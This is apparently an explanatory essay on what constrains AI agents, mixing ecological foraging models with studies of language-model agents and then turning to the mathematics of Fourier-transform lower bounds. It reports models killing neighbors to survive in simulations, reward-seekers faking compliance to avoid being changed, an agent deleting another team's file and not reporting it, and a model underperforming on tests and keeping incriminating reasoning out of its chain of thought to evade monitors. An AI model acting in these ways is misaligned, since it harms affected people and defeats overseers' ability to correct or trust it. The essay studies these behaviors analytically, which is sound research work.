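Suppose a bird can nest in a valley or on a hill. Three years in four are dry on average. In a dry year, each valley nest leads to three nests the next year and every hill nest fails, while in a wet year the reverse happens. A bird that always nests in the valley leaves 2.25 nests on average, compared with about 1.9 for one that picks the valley three times in four. But the first wet year wipes out a family that always nests in the valley. If each member independently picks the valley with a probability of three-quarters, the family grows by about 71 percent a year in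 the long run, faster than with any other probability. A program rewarded for the number of nests next year would learn to choose the valley every time.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model of this kind to AI agents. It treats the deployed copies of a model, or its successive versions, as a *lineage* whose members all face the same situation at once. Selection among AI systems could then favor something different from what the reward formula favors, because people also decide which models to copy and which to retire.

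The two processes also change different things. Under natural selection, a gene becomes more or less common as some animals die and others breed. Training adjusts the network itself, including the computations inside the AI that influence its actions, which *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) calls cognitive patterns. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes the usual assumption that when a behavior earns a high reward, the model becomes more skilled at it and the motive behind it grows stronger at the expense of other motives.

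A language model may pick up several motives from its training text before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, which one would expect if motives that the model already acts on frequently get more chances to be rewarded. Two models that start with different motives could therefore end up with different motives even when trained with the same reward and the same limits.

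Training is also brief. Each of Wispinski's agents trained for about 13 days, and once training stops, reward no longer changes the network. A great tit that forages badly this winter may still leave fewer young, whereas a language model that behaves badly after release will keep doing so until someone notices and retrains or replaces it.

### Several motives for one record

If training works this way, people should be able to learn something about a model's motives by studying its training environments. They could ask which behaviors earned reward, which motives would produce those behaviors, and how many environments each motive would have worked in. The patch foragers support this approach, since the training discount predicted how their stays would differ from the standard theorem's prediction. The o3 results fit it too. Tracking the grader works in many environments, and the checkpoints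 did more of it as training went on.

The main objection is that several motives could explain the same rewarded behavior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously similar motives that are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The next table compares three possible motives for a model that has earned high reward throughout training.

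| Motive | The grader rewards what developers want | The grader wants something else | No grader is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what developers want | Does it | Follows the developers | Still follows the developers |
| Earn the grader's approval for its own sake | Does it | Follows the grader | Unclear |
| Earn approval to avoid being changed, and so protect another goal | Does it | Follows the grader | Pursues the other goal |

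Ordinary training reliably covers only the first column, where all three models behave the same way. Observers of the medical AI had a similar problem, because two world models fitted all its past decisions but led to different decisions in the new hospital. Here, observers may be unsure of the model's goals even if they know its beliefs exactly.

Højmark and colleagues created the situation in the second column artificially, which let them separate the first motive from the other two. Their method can't separate the second from the third, as they acknowledge, because models with either motive follow the grader whenever they think it is watching.

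More training may not settle the matter either. If a grader penalizes a reward-seeking model for breaking promises, the model will stop breaking them in front of that grader, whether it has learned to value honesty or only that this grader checks for it.

The training record makes some motives unlikely. A forager that wanted to stay out of patches would have earned no reward, so training would have selected against it. But a motive that didn't affect behavior during training wouldn't have reduced the model's reward, so a perfect score can't rule it out.

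## Language-model agents on an energy budget

Ecologists can predict a good deal about an animal's behavior from how much energy it has left. Researchers have built simulated worlds in which language models must also earn energy to keep running. The researchers can give different models the same energy budget and test whether the same constraint produces the same behavior.

### Two agents and 40 units of energy

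Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy on each step it moves and 1 on each step it stays put. An agent that reaches food gains 50 units, and one that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also give energy to a neighbor, or kill the neighbor and take its energy. The researchers give the agents these rules but don't tell them to survive.

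In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Together they use at least 2 units a step, so they can't both last longer than about 20 steps. If one kills the other immediately and then stays still, it can last about 40 steps, which is the limit for any agent, however clever.

Eight models faced these limits. In a second test, the researchers told each model to fetch treasure within 20 steps, but the route crossed poison that would soon kill it. The next table gives the number of trials, out of six, in which each model behaved in a certain way.

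| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Masumori and Ikegami report percentages, such as 83.3 percent for GPT-4o's attacks, without stating the number of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials, and the standard deviations confirm this. If only one trial in a set includes any sharing, the standard deviation divided by the average equals the square root of the number of trials. For Claude Sonnet 4, this ratio is 0.816/0.333, or about 2.45, the square root of 6.

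Six trials can't measure a rate precisely. A model that attacked 39 percent of the time would still make no attacks in six trials about 5 percent of the time. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is probably real, since two models with the same tendency would differ this much only about 1.5 percent of the time. The evidence that calling the situation a game changed GPT-4o's behavior is weaker, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

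The game version added one sentence to the instructions, "You are a player in a simulation game," and did not change the energy rules. GPT-4o attacked less in this version, and Masumori and Ikegami suggest this is because its aggression under the standard instructions reflects a genuine survival instinct. It seems at least as likely that the model continues whatever story the prompt suggests. The standard instructions mention dying and killing, and the agent has to describe its "thoughts and feelings" at every step. Milder words for killing made little difference in preliminary tests, but the agent would still have been in a story about staying alive.

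The poison test also counts against survival as the currency. An agent that maximized its survival should attack in the first test and refuse to enter the poison in the second, but only GPT-4o usually did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always obeyed the order to cross the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in five trials but usually refused to cross. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, so larger models were not generally more aggressive, contrary to Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion.

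Models also varied in how well they foraged when there was plenty of food. In another experiment, single agents gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt gave the food's position as coordinates instead of on a map drawn in text characters. The best of them, GPT-4.1, collected almost 3,000 units in 200 steps. An agent can eat at most one 50-unit item per step, so the rules limit the total to 10,000 units, more than three times what any model collected.

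### Paying for every token

In that world, an agent could think as long as it liked for free. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charged agents for thinking. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token costs energy, including those in the model's reasoning. The cost is

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*,

where *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the model's size, roughly in billions of adjustable numbers. A model of size 4 pays 0.03 units per token, and a model of size 9 pays 0.045.

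Each simulated day, the agents recommend actions to one another. Each agent then chooses to answer an exam question, donate energy or do nothing. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty, and agents that solve the same question split the reward. A size-9 model that writes more than 200 / 0.045, or about 4,444, tokens in a day therefore uses more energy than it can earn from an easy question. The limit for a size-4 model is about 6,667. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down until another agent donates to it.

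Hansen and colleagues used five small models and ran each version five times for 30 days. They told the agents to stay active and to maximize either their own energy or the whole group's. In one variation, they removed the size penalty, so every model used 0.015 units of energy per token. The table gives the average number of days each model stayed active.

| Model and size | Own energy, with size penalty | Group's energy, with size penalty | Either goal, no size penalty |
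|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B (4) | 30.0 | 23.8 | 30.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (4) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (4) | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (8) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (9) | 5.2 | 10.4 | 30.0 |

Removing the penalty also made tokens cheaper for everyone. The price fell by half for the smallest models and by two-thirds for Qwen3.5-9B.

When Qwen3.5-9B was maximizing its own energy with the size penalty, it used 451 units a day. Without the penalty, it solved 56 percent of the medium questions it tried and 34 percent of the hard ones. At those rates, it would earn an average of 280 units per attempt at a medium question and 272 per attempt at a hard one. An easy question never earns more than 200. If its success rates were similar with the penalty, no type of question could have replaced the energy it used, which would explain why it shut down so early. Without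 the penalty, it used only 153 units a day, which it could easily earn back.

This calculation requires knowing how much the language model writes, and an optimality model would get that wrong. It would predict that an agent maximizing its energy writes less when each token uses three times as much energy, since the prompt stated the energy per token. Dividing Qwen3.5-9B's daily energy use by the energy per token gives about 10,000 tokens a day at both rates, and the other four models' daily token counts also changed by about 5 percent or less. Perhaps models this small can't control how long they reason. Qwen3.5-9B did use much less energy per day when the goal was the group's energy, though an agent revived by a small donation may not have had much to use.

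### Changing one sentence of the objective

Agents told to maximize their own energy never donated any in the standard version. When they were told to maximize "the TOTAL energy of ALL agents combined," donations made up 29 percent of Gemma4-E4B's actions and between 3 and 13 percent for three of the other models. Almost all the donations went to the two largest models. Gemma4-E4B gave away so much that it shut down at least once in two of the five runs, which never happened when it was maximizing its own energy. The prices, rewards and models were the same for both objectives.

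These donations probably didn't serve the stated objective. A donation moves energy from one agent to another, so it raises the group's total only if the recipient then earns more than it spends. Qwen3.5-9B earned about 36 units for every 100 it spent, so reviving it reduced the total. Someone who took the prompt's objective as the agents' currency would have predicted that they would leave Qwen3.5-9B switched off. The agents may have been following the instruction to stay active on one another's behalf, or a general habit of helpfulness from training. When Hansen and colleagues removed the size penalty, no agent shut down, and none donated under either objective.

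When the three small models worked for themselves, they still lasted all 30 days with six questions a day instead of twelve. Each agent could attempt only one question a day, so six were enough for all five. Removing the agents' memory of earlier days didn't change any price or reward, but it raised the share of hard questions they attempted from 38 to 57 percent when they worked for themselves.

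The agents also rarely sabotaged one another. In another variation, an agent could spend 10 units to make a question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times across all the runs. Sabotage also used up the agent's action for the day, so it could not answer a question that day.

### How clever a forager can afford to be

The larger models in the Energy Society couldn't earn enough to sustain their extra thinking. Bhat and Redner (2022), in *How Smart Should a Forager Be?*, studied the same trade-off in an imaginary animal. The animal wanders at random until it comes within its detection range *R* of food, then walks straight to the food. In this model, a smarter animal has a longer detection range. The animal uses *B* + α*R* units of energy a day, where *B* is what it would use without any intelligence and α is the extra energy it uses per day for each kilometer of range.

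The animal lives longest with an intermediate range. A very short range costs a little energy and finds hardly any extra food, so a slightly intelligent forager actually does slightly worse than one with no intelligence. A very long range reveals food that the animal will starve before reaching. The best range is the distance the animal can walk on a full stomach. If a full animal stores *E* units of energy and covers *v* kilometers a day, then

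*R* = *vE* / (*B* + α*R*).

For a 1-kilogram animal, Bhat and Redner use an energy store of 2.5 megajoules, a speed of 0.6 kilometers a day and a basic energy use of 0.9 megajoules a day. The best range is about 1.44 kilometers if each kilometer of range requires 0.1 megajoules a day, and about 1.05 kilometers if it requires 0.5. The best level of intelligence therefore falls by only about a quarter when each kilometer requires five times as much energy. Bhat and Redner's simulations also show that the best level depends only weakly on this energy requirement.

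The model predicts which animals will live longest, given how much energy intelligence uses. Physiology determines that amount for an animal, but Hansen and colleagues chose it for their agents. When they changed one number, the largest language model went from being the first to shut down to surviving every run. Outside a simulation, a company can keep paying for a model that loses money, and the price of AI work has been falling quickly, so an agent that is too expensive to run now may soon be affordable.

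### Same model, same energy, different societies

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, used one model throughout and varied its instructions, memory and surroundings. Differences between models therefore can't explain differences in behavior across its experiments. Each run began with 20 agents on a grid. Every agent started with 50 units of energy and could live for at most 100 steps. Agents could eat, reproduce, give or steal energy, and leave written notes for others to find. A run ended when the population died out or after 3,000 steps.

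| Version | Average duration in steps |
|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, little guidance, memory of one step | 1,671 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 |
| Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 |
| Memory of 20 steps | 755 |
| Memory of 20 steps and abundant food | 419 |
| Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 |

The populations encouraged to be creative lasted little longer than a single lifetime. Their agents wrote almost 10 notes each but neglected eating and reproducing. These populations had the same food, starting energy and maximum lifespan as the standard populations, which lasted about 15 times as long.

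Among agents with a 20-step memory, those with abundant food died out sooner, although an ecologist would expect more food to help a population last longer. The researchers used another language model to label behavior. By its labels, the agents with abundant food were more aggressive than the standard agents and sometimes stole energy from agents that entered their territory. Each version had only five runs, so the difference between 755 and 419 steps could be due to chance, though chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between 1,671 and 108.

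### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The agents in these worlds had no real work to do. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over the same 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

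OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent, so models from the same company also differed widely. Gray Swan ran each scenario variant five times, for at least 125 runs per model, so these rates are much more reliable than those from six trials.

Models given the same task can still face different constraints. A more capable model may be able to finish honestly where a weaker one can't, which could explain some of the difference in cheating. This explanation is less convincing for the deleted file, because leaving the file alone or reporting the problem takes little skill. Differences in what the models learned to pursue may also matter, as they did for o3, which broke promises more often when it believed the grader would reward it.

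### Role-play and deployment

GPT-4o may have been role-playing when it attacked its neighbor, but the experiment still counts against the idea that constraints determine behavior. If they did, all eight models would have behaved much the same way with 20 units of energy. Because the claim is general, a counterexample from a toy world is enough to refute it.

These simulations are a poor guide to how often an agent will behave badly at work. If one sentence about a game can reduce attacks from five trials to one, the many differences between a grid and an office could change the rate by any amount. The models were also small or have since been superseded. Hansen and colleagues present their results only as possible patterns and warn that different wording could change them.

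Gray Swan's tasks are closer to real work, and cheating on them is harder to explain as acting out a story. In similar tests for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute didn't prompt any model to cheat. It used another language model to look for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because this monitor can miss cases. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such models are likely to cause worse trouble when more is at stake. That is plausible, but researchers would have to test the same models at low and high stakes to establish it.

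### What a budget can limit

A company that gives an agent 100,000 tokens and no way to get more knows that the agent will stop by the time it has written them, whatever it is trying to do. In the Energy Society, however, donations let agents outlast their own budgets, and some agents asked for donations even when they were competing. Qwen3.5-9B stayed active for twice as many days on average when the other agents were working for the group.

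An agent can do a great deal of harm within its budget, because harmful actions often take little energy. Killing a neighbor took a single step on the grid, and sabotaging a question used no more energy than a size-4 model uses to write about 330 tokens. Deleting another team's file takes one short command. A company could hardly make a budget small enough to prevent such actions without also preventing useful work. A smaller budget might even encourage them, since an agent without enough energy to do a task properly may still have enough to take a harmful shortcut.

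## How much a language model can reason unseen

A token budget limits how much a model can write, and the structure of its network limits how much it can work out between one token and the next. People can calculate the second limit without knowing anything about the model's thoughts.

The limit matters because companies try to supervise models by reading what they write. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers. In July 2026 several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford pointed out that investigators had few ways to reconstruct the attack other than reading the models' chains of thought (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*). If a model could plan an attack without writing anything down, investigators would have much less evidence to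 work from.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Most language models are *transformers*, networks made of stacked layers. To produce a token, the network passes numbers up the stack from the lowest layer to the highest. Each layer can also use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. But a high layer's result can reach a lower layer only through the text. The top layer's output determines the next token, and the lowest layer takes that token as input when the network starts on the following one.

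Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a layer can do one step. A network with 50 layers can do 50 steps before it has to write something down to continue, so it must write at least three times before it reaches the answer. If the steps didn't depend on one another, a wide enough layer could do them all at once, and the model wouldn't have to write anything before answering.

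### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They used *circuit depth*, a measure from the theory of computation, rather than counting layers, because engineers disagree about what a layer is and some layers do more than others. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations on one or two numbers, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of 3, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last two.

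A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that gives the same outputs. The definition excludes extremely large circuits, because a giant table of every possible question and its answer would otherwise make any network count as shallow. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of computation between points that people can read. In an ordinary transformer those points are the tokens, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of the calculation that produces a single token.

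Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights and adds up the results. The hidden units then replace any negative total with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
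| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The first hidden layer does no addition because there is only one input. If both hidden layers had eight units instead of four, the network would do 80 multiplications instead of 24, but its depth would rise only from 9 to 11.

The same method gives upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, for the longest text each model accepts. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

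| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 steps for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest possible circuit for a network this big, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the steps in one reasonable circuit, which gives an upper limit on the true depth.

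### Loops, hidden states and memories

The bound holds only if results return to the network through the text alone, and some designs also return them another way. Suppose a network takes 5,000 steps to produce a token.

| Design | Longest chain that people can't read |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 5,000 steps |
| Looped transformer that runs the whole network three times per token | 15,000 steps |
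| Network that feeds its final numbers back in 1,000 times without writing | 5,000,000 steps |
| Network with an unreadable memory that it keeps updating from task to task | No fixed limit |

The ordinary transformer also does 5 million steps in total, but it produces a token that people can read after every 5,000 steps. Feeding the numbers back directly is called *latent* chain of thought, and researchers at Meta have tried it in a small model. Older *recurrent* networks pass a hidden state from each token to the next, so their opaque depth grows with the length of the text.

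### Deciding what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points people can read, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgment. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from its outputs at a given point, or asking how far training pushed those outputs toward ordinary human language.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give a more exact definition in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, which a company can apply before it trains a model. They call an output *natural-language-rooted* if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. After that, developers must not add new symbols or strings of numbers to what the model can output there, or train it to use the words as a code for some other kind of data. Training also must not tune the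 outputs directly, as it tunes the network's inner layers. The longest chain between such outputs is the model's *NLS depth*.

Under the definition of NLS depth, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary training turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule because nobody can know before training whether the text will stay legible. A model can therefore have a low NLS depth even though no one can follow what it writes.

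Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 steps instead of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B when they count any operation on two 32-bit values as one step and let two 16-bit numbers share one value. Twenty-two of the model's layers take 73 steps each, four take 79 each, and choosing the token takes 32. The network is the same in both calculations, so a depth of 2,000 or 4,000 means little without the definition of a step. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that companies with secret designs report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

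### Deeper only slowly, so far

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a text of *S* tokens, NLS depth is roughly

*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and about a million tokens, that is 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340 steps. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, but doubling the width would add only 240 steps.

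Developers have mostly made models wider and had them reason longer in writing. Sheffield and colleagues found that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, depth grows roughly as the number of parameters in use to the power 0.26, so a model that uses 16 times as many parameters is only about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double every three or four years. No open model that reasons in writing has an NLS depth above 17,000.

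Two open models are much deeper than their number of layers would suggest. Kimi-K3 carries some information from one part of the text to the next in a hidden state, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 of the steps counted toward its depth come from a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and isn't learned in training. Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high score as a flaw in their measure, since those steps could hardly contain any reasoning.

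The slow trend reflects engineers' choices, which can change. In September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4," according to Sheffield and colleagues' *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026). Outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth, so they can't turn that into a number. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

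A conventional network has a fixed depth, but the number of loops in a looped model may be easy to change. Researchers trained one small model with up to 32 loops and ran it with 64. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's coauthors, worried that Astra might have a similar "dial," currently set low, that OpenAI could turn up later. More loops may not be worth the extra computation, though, since the larger looped models that researchers have described use only two to four.

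### What models can do without writing

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave three fairly small open models the same problems twice, once asking for an immediate answer and once letting them reason in writing. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, on school arithmetic.

| Arithmetic steps in the problem | Problems | Correct without written reasoning | Correct with it |
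|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The model needed its written reasoning most when one step depended on many others, which fits the argument about layers. The gap was about as large on versions of the problems with different names and numbers, so the model hadn't simply memorized the answers.

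These failures came from what the model had learned to do in one pass, not from the bound on depth. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, a 64-layer network of this width has a depth of around 5,000, where a single step can be any operation on two numbers, so six additions or multiplications would fit hundreds of times over. A better-trained model of the same depth could do more.

Astra can do far more unseen reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) describes how Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to immediately answer questions that require several facts in a row. In one, the model had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. In harder versions, the model first had to identify the city.

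| How the question identified Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts, and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of them. The post puts Astra's limit at about four or five facts in a row and Sol's at two or three.

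Looping could explain the improvement. A network seems to look up many of its facts in its lower layers. By the time an ordinary transformer has identified the inventor, the result may be in too high a layer for it to look up another fact. A looped transformer runs the lower layers again, and it carries back much more information than a single written token could hold. This is only a hypothesis, and OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent.

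*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) covers a broader set of 37 tests, also without chain of thought. Astra did at least as well as the older GPT-5.5 on 33 of them. It solved 77 percent of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.5, and 78 percent of chess puzzles, compared with 34 percent. The difference was smaller on sudoku, where Astra scored 31 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 25 percent.

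The testers also tried to estimate Astra's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about 3 minutes. The calculation gave 2.5 hours for Astra, but Astra had answered nearly everything correctly on ten of the tests, which left too few hard problems to locate its limit. The testers then added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed Astra would score zero on all of them, and got 19 minutes. Their final range was 8 minutes to an hour.

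One commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of the real tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours, and preferred to say only that its horizon was "somewhere north of 8 minutes," which seems fairer. A single figure also doesn't describe Astra well because its horizon on individual tests ranged from 15 seconds for a number puzzle to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage.

Even so, doubling a model's depth may much more than double its time horizon. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a rough estimate from open models that the time horizon doubles with each 1.3-fold increase in layers. At that rate, twice as many layers would multiply it by about six, turning 3 minutes into 19. The exact match with Astra's estimate is probably luck, because looping the same layers may help less than adding new ones, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much deeper Astra is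 than GPT-5.5.

### More room to work side by side

A limit on a model's depth doesn't determine how much it can do in parallel. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) inserted meaningless filler, such as a list of numbers, before models gave their answers. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no reasoning, yet it raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on some tasks. In the Astra tests, 500 filler tokens raised the model's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points.

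Filler tokens give the network more positions to work in but hardly change the depth, because people choose them in advance and they can't carry a result back to the lower layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) therefore applies the same limit to filler as to a single pass through the network, and also to models that have learned to skip their written steps. Extra computation may not fully explain why filler helps, however. Baherwani and colleagues found one task on which filler helped even when it couldn't draw on the question at all.

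### A guarantee that begins at 10⁸⁰ tokens

Opaque serial depth limits how many steps a language model can reason unseen, but we can't use it to determine which tasks need more. Theorists widely believe that shallow circuits can't do some kinds of planning, though they haven't proved it.

A theorem that Chen, Peng and Wu published in 2024 does name a task. It concerns following a chain of lookups, each of which depends on the result of the last, with as many lookups as the network has layers. Let *H* be the network's bandwidth, the number of bits that a layer's attention heads can pass on for each token. (Attention heads are the parts that fetch information from earlier tokens.) An *L*-layer transformer is certain to fail at the task, unless it writes down intermediate steps, once the prompt reaches

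*n*\* = *H*^(2^(4*L*)) tokens.

With one layer, the exponent is 2⁴ = 16. If the bandwidth is 100,000, the guarantee begins at 100,000¹⁶ = 10⁸⁰ tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. With two layers, it begins at 10¹²⁸⁰ tokens. For a real model with 28 layers, Kurtulush calculates that it begins at a number of tokens with more than 10³⁴ digits.

The theorem is true, but it doesn't rule out anything that anyone could ever ask a model to do. Kurtulush first presented his hypotheses as predictions from the theorem, and later described it only as motivation. The depth figures for Gemma at least apply to prompts that people really use, but they may still be too high to help much. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who has asked specialists in circuit complexity about this kind of argument.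 So far, they think a bound on depth has to be very low to be useful.

### Aims and honest words

Like the limit on an animal's feeding day, a depth bound holds whatever the model is trying to do, so it doesn't show what the model will use its hidden steps for. Some harmful behavior may need very few of them. The multi-hop post puts deliberately doing badly on a test at zero to three steps, and escaping a company's control at many. These are guesses, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected.

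Measuring depth between tokens is also useful only if the tokens mean what they appear to mean. A model could in principle hide a message to itself in an innocent-looking sentence. Its reasoning would then pass through the text, as the bound requires, but people would misread it. A model may also leave out the incriminating part. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Looping may not be the cause, since Pachocki expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor for reasons that don't depend on the network's design.

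OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text. The company takes this as a sign that, for now, Astra's ability to evade monitoring is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

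## Limits that hold and limits that were only assumed

Predicting what an agent will do, or what it can't do, depends on knowing its real constraints. Some supposed constraints only reflect what nobody has managed to do yet. In the fall of 2026, AI systems beat a limit on the *Fourier transform* that most specialists had believed in for decades.

### A calculation with a famous shortcut

The discrete Fourier transform takes *n* samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and calculates how much of each frequency the signal contains. Each of the *n* results is a weighted sum of all *n* samples, so calculating them separately takes about *n*² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a much faster method, the *fast Fourier transform* (FFT), which reuses intermediate sums.

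With four samples, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the results are

*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*,
*a* + *ib* − *c* − *id*,
*a* − *b* + *c* − *d*,
*a* − *ib* − *c* + *id*,

where *i* is the square root of −1. If a step combines two numbers, each result takes 3 steps on its own, or 12 in total. The FFT first calculates *a* + *c*, *a* − *c*, *b* + *d* and *b* − *d*. Each result then needs only one more step, so the total is 8.

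For longer signals, the FFT splits the transform into two transforms, each half as long, then splits those, and so on. Splitting takes about log₂ *n* rounds and each round adds about *n* steps, so the total is about *n* log₂ *n*. For 1,048,576 samples, that is about 21 million steps instead of more than a trillion.

### Why people believed in the limit

A *lower bound* is a statement that no method can use fewer than a certain number of steps. Computer scientists have proved one for sorting by comparison. Four cards can be in 24 orders. Each comparison of two cards has two possible outcomes, so four comparisons have at most 16 combinations of outcomes, too few to distinguish 24 orders. Sorting four cards can therefore take five comparisons, however clever the sorter is. For *n* cards, the same argument gives a lower bound of about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons.

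The mathematician John Cook points out in *Faster Fourier Transform* (2026) that *n* log *n* steps is provably the best possible for sorting, but only seemed to be for the Fourier transform. Ailon wrote in *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) that, without very strong assumptions, nobody had proved a minimum higher than the obvious one of about *n* steps. For a million samples, the true minimum could have been anywhere between roughly 1 million and 21 million steps. *Tighter Fourier Transform Complexity Tradeoffs* (2014) called the question one of the most important open problems in theoretical computer science.

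The main evidence for the higher figure was that able people had looked for a faster method since the 1960s and hadn't found one. That evidence partly reflected what the searchers had done, just as a moose's feeding limit partly reflects the moose's behavior when it is estimated from how long the moose fed. It was reasonable evidence about what people would achieve the next year, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable searcher could achieve.

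Other proofs applied only under restrictions. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved one for calculations in which no weight is larger than 1. He tracked a quantity called a determinant, which starts at 1 and at most doubles with each step. For the Fourier transform of *n* samples, it has to reach *n*^(*n*/2), so the calculation needs at least ½*n* log₂ *n* steps, or about 10 million for a million samples.

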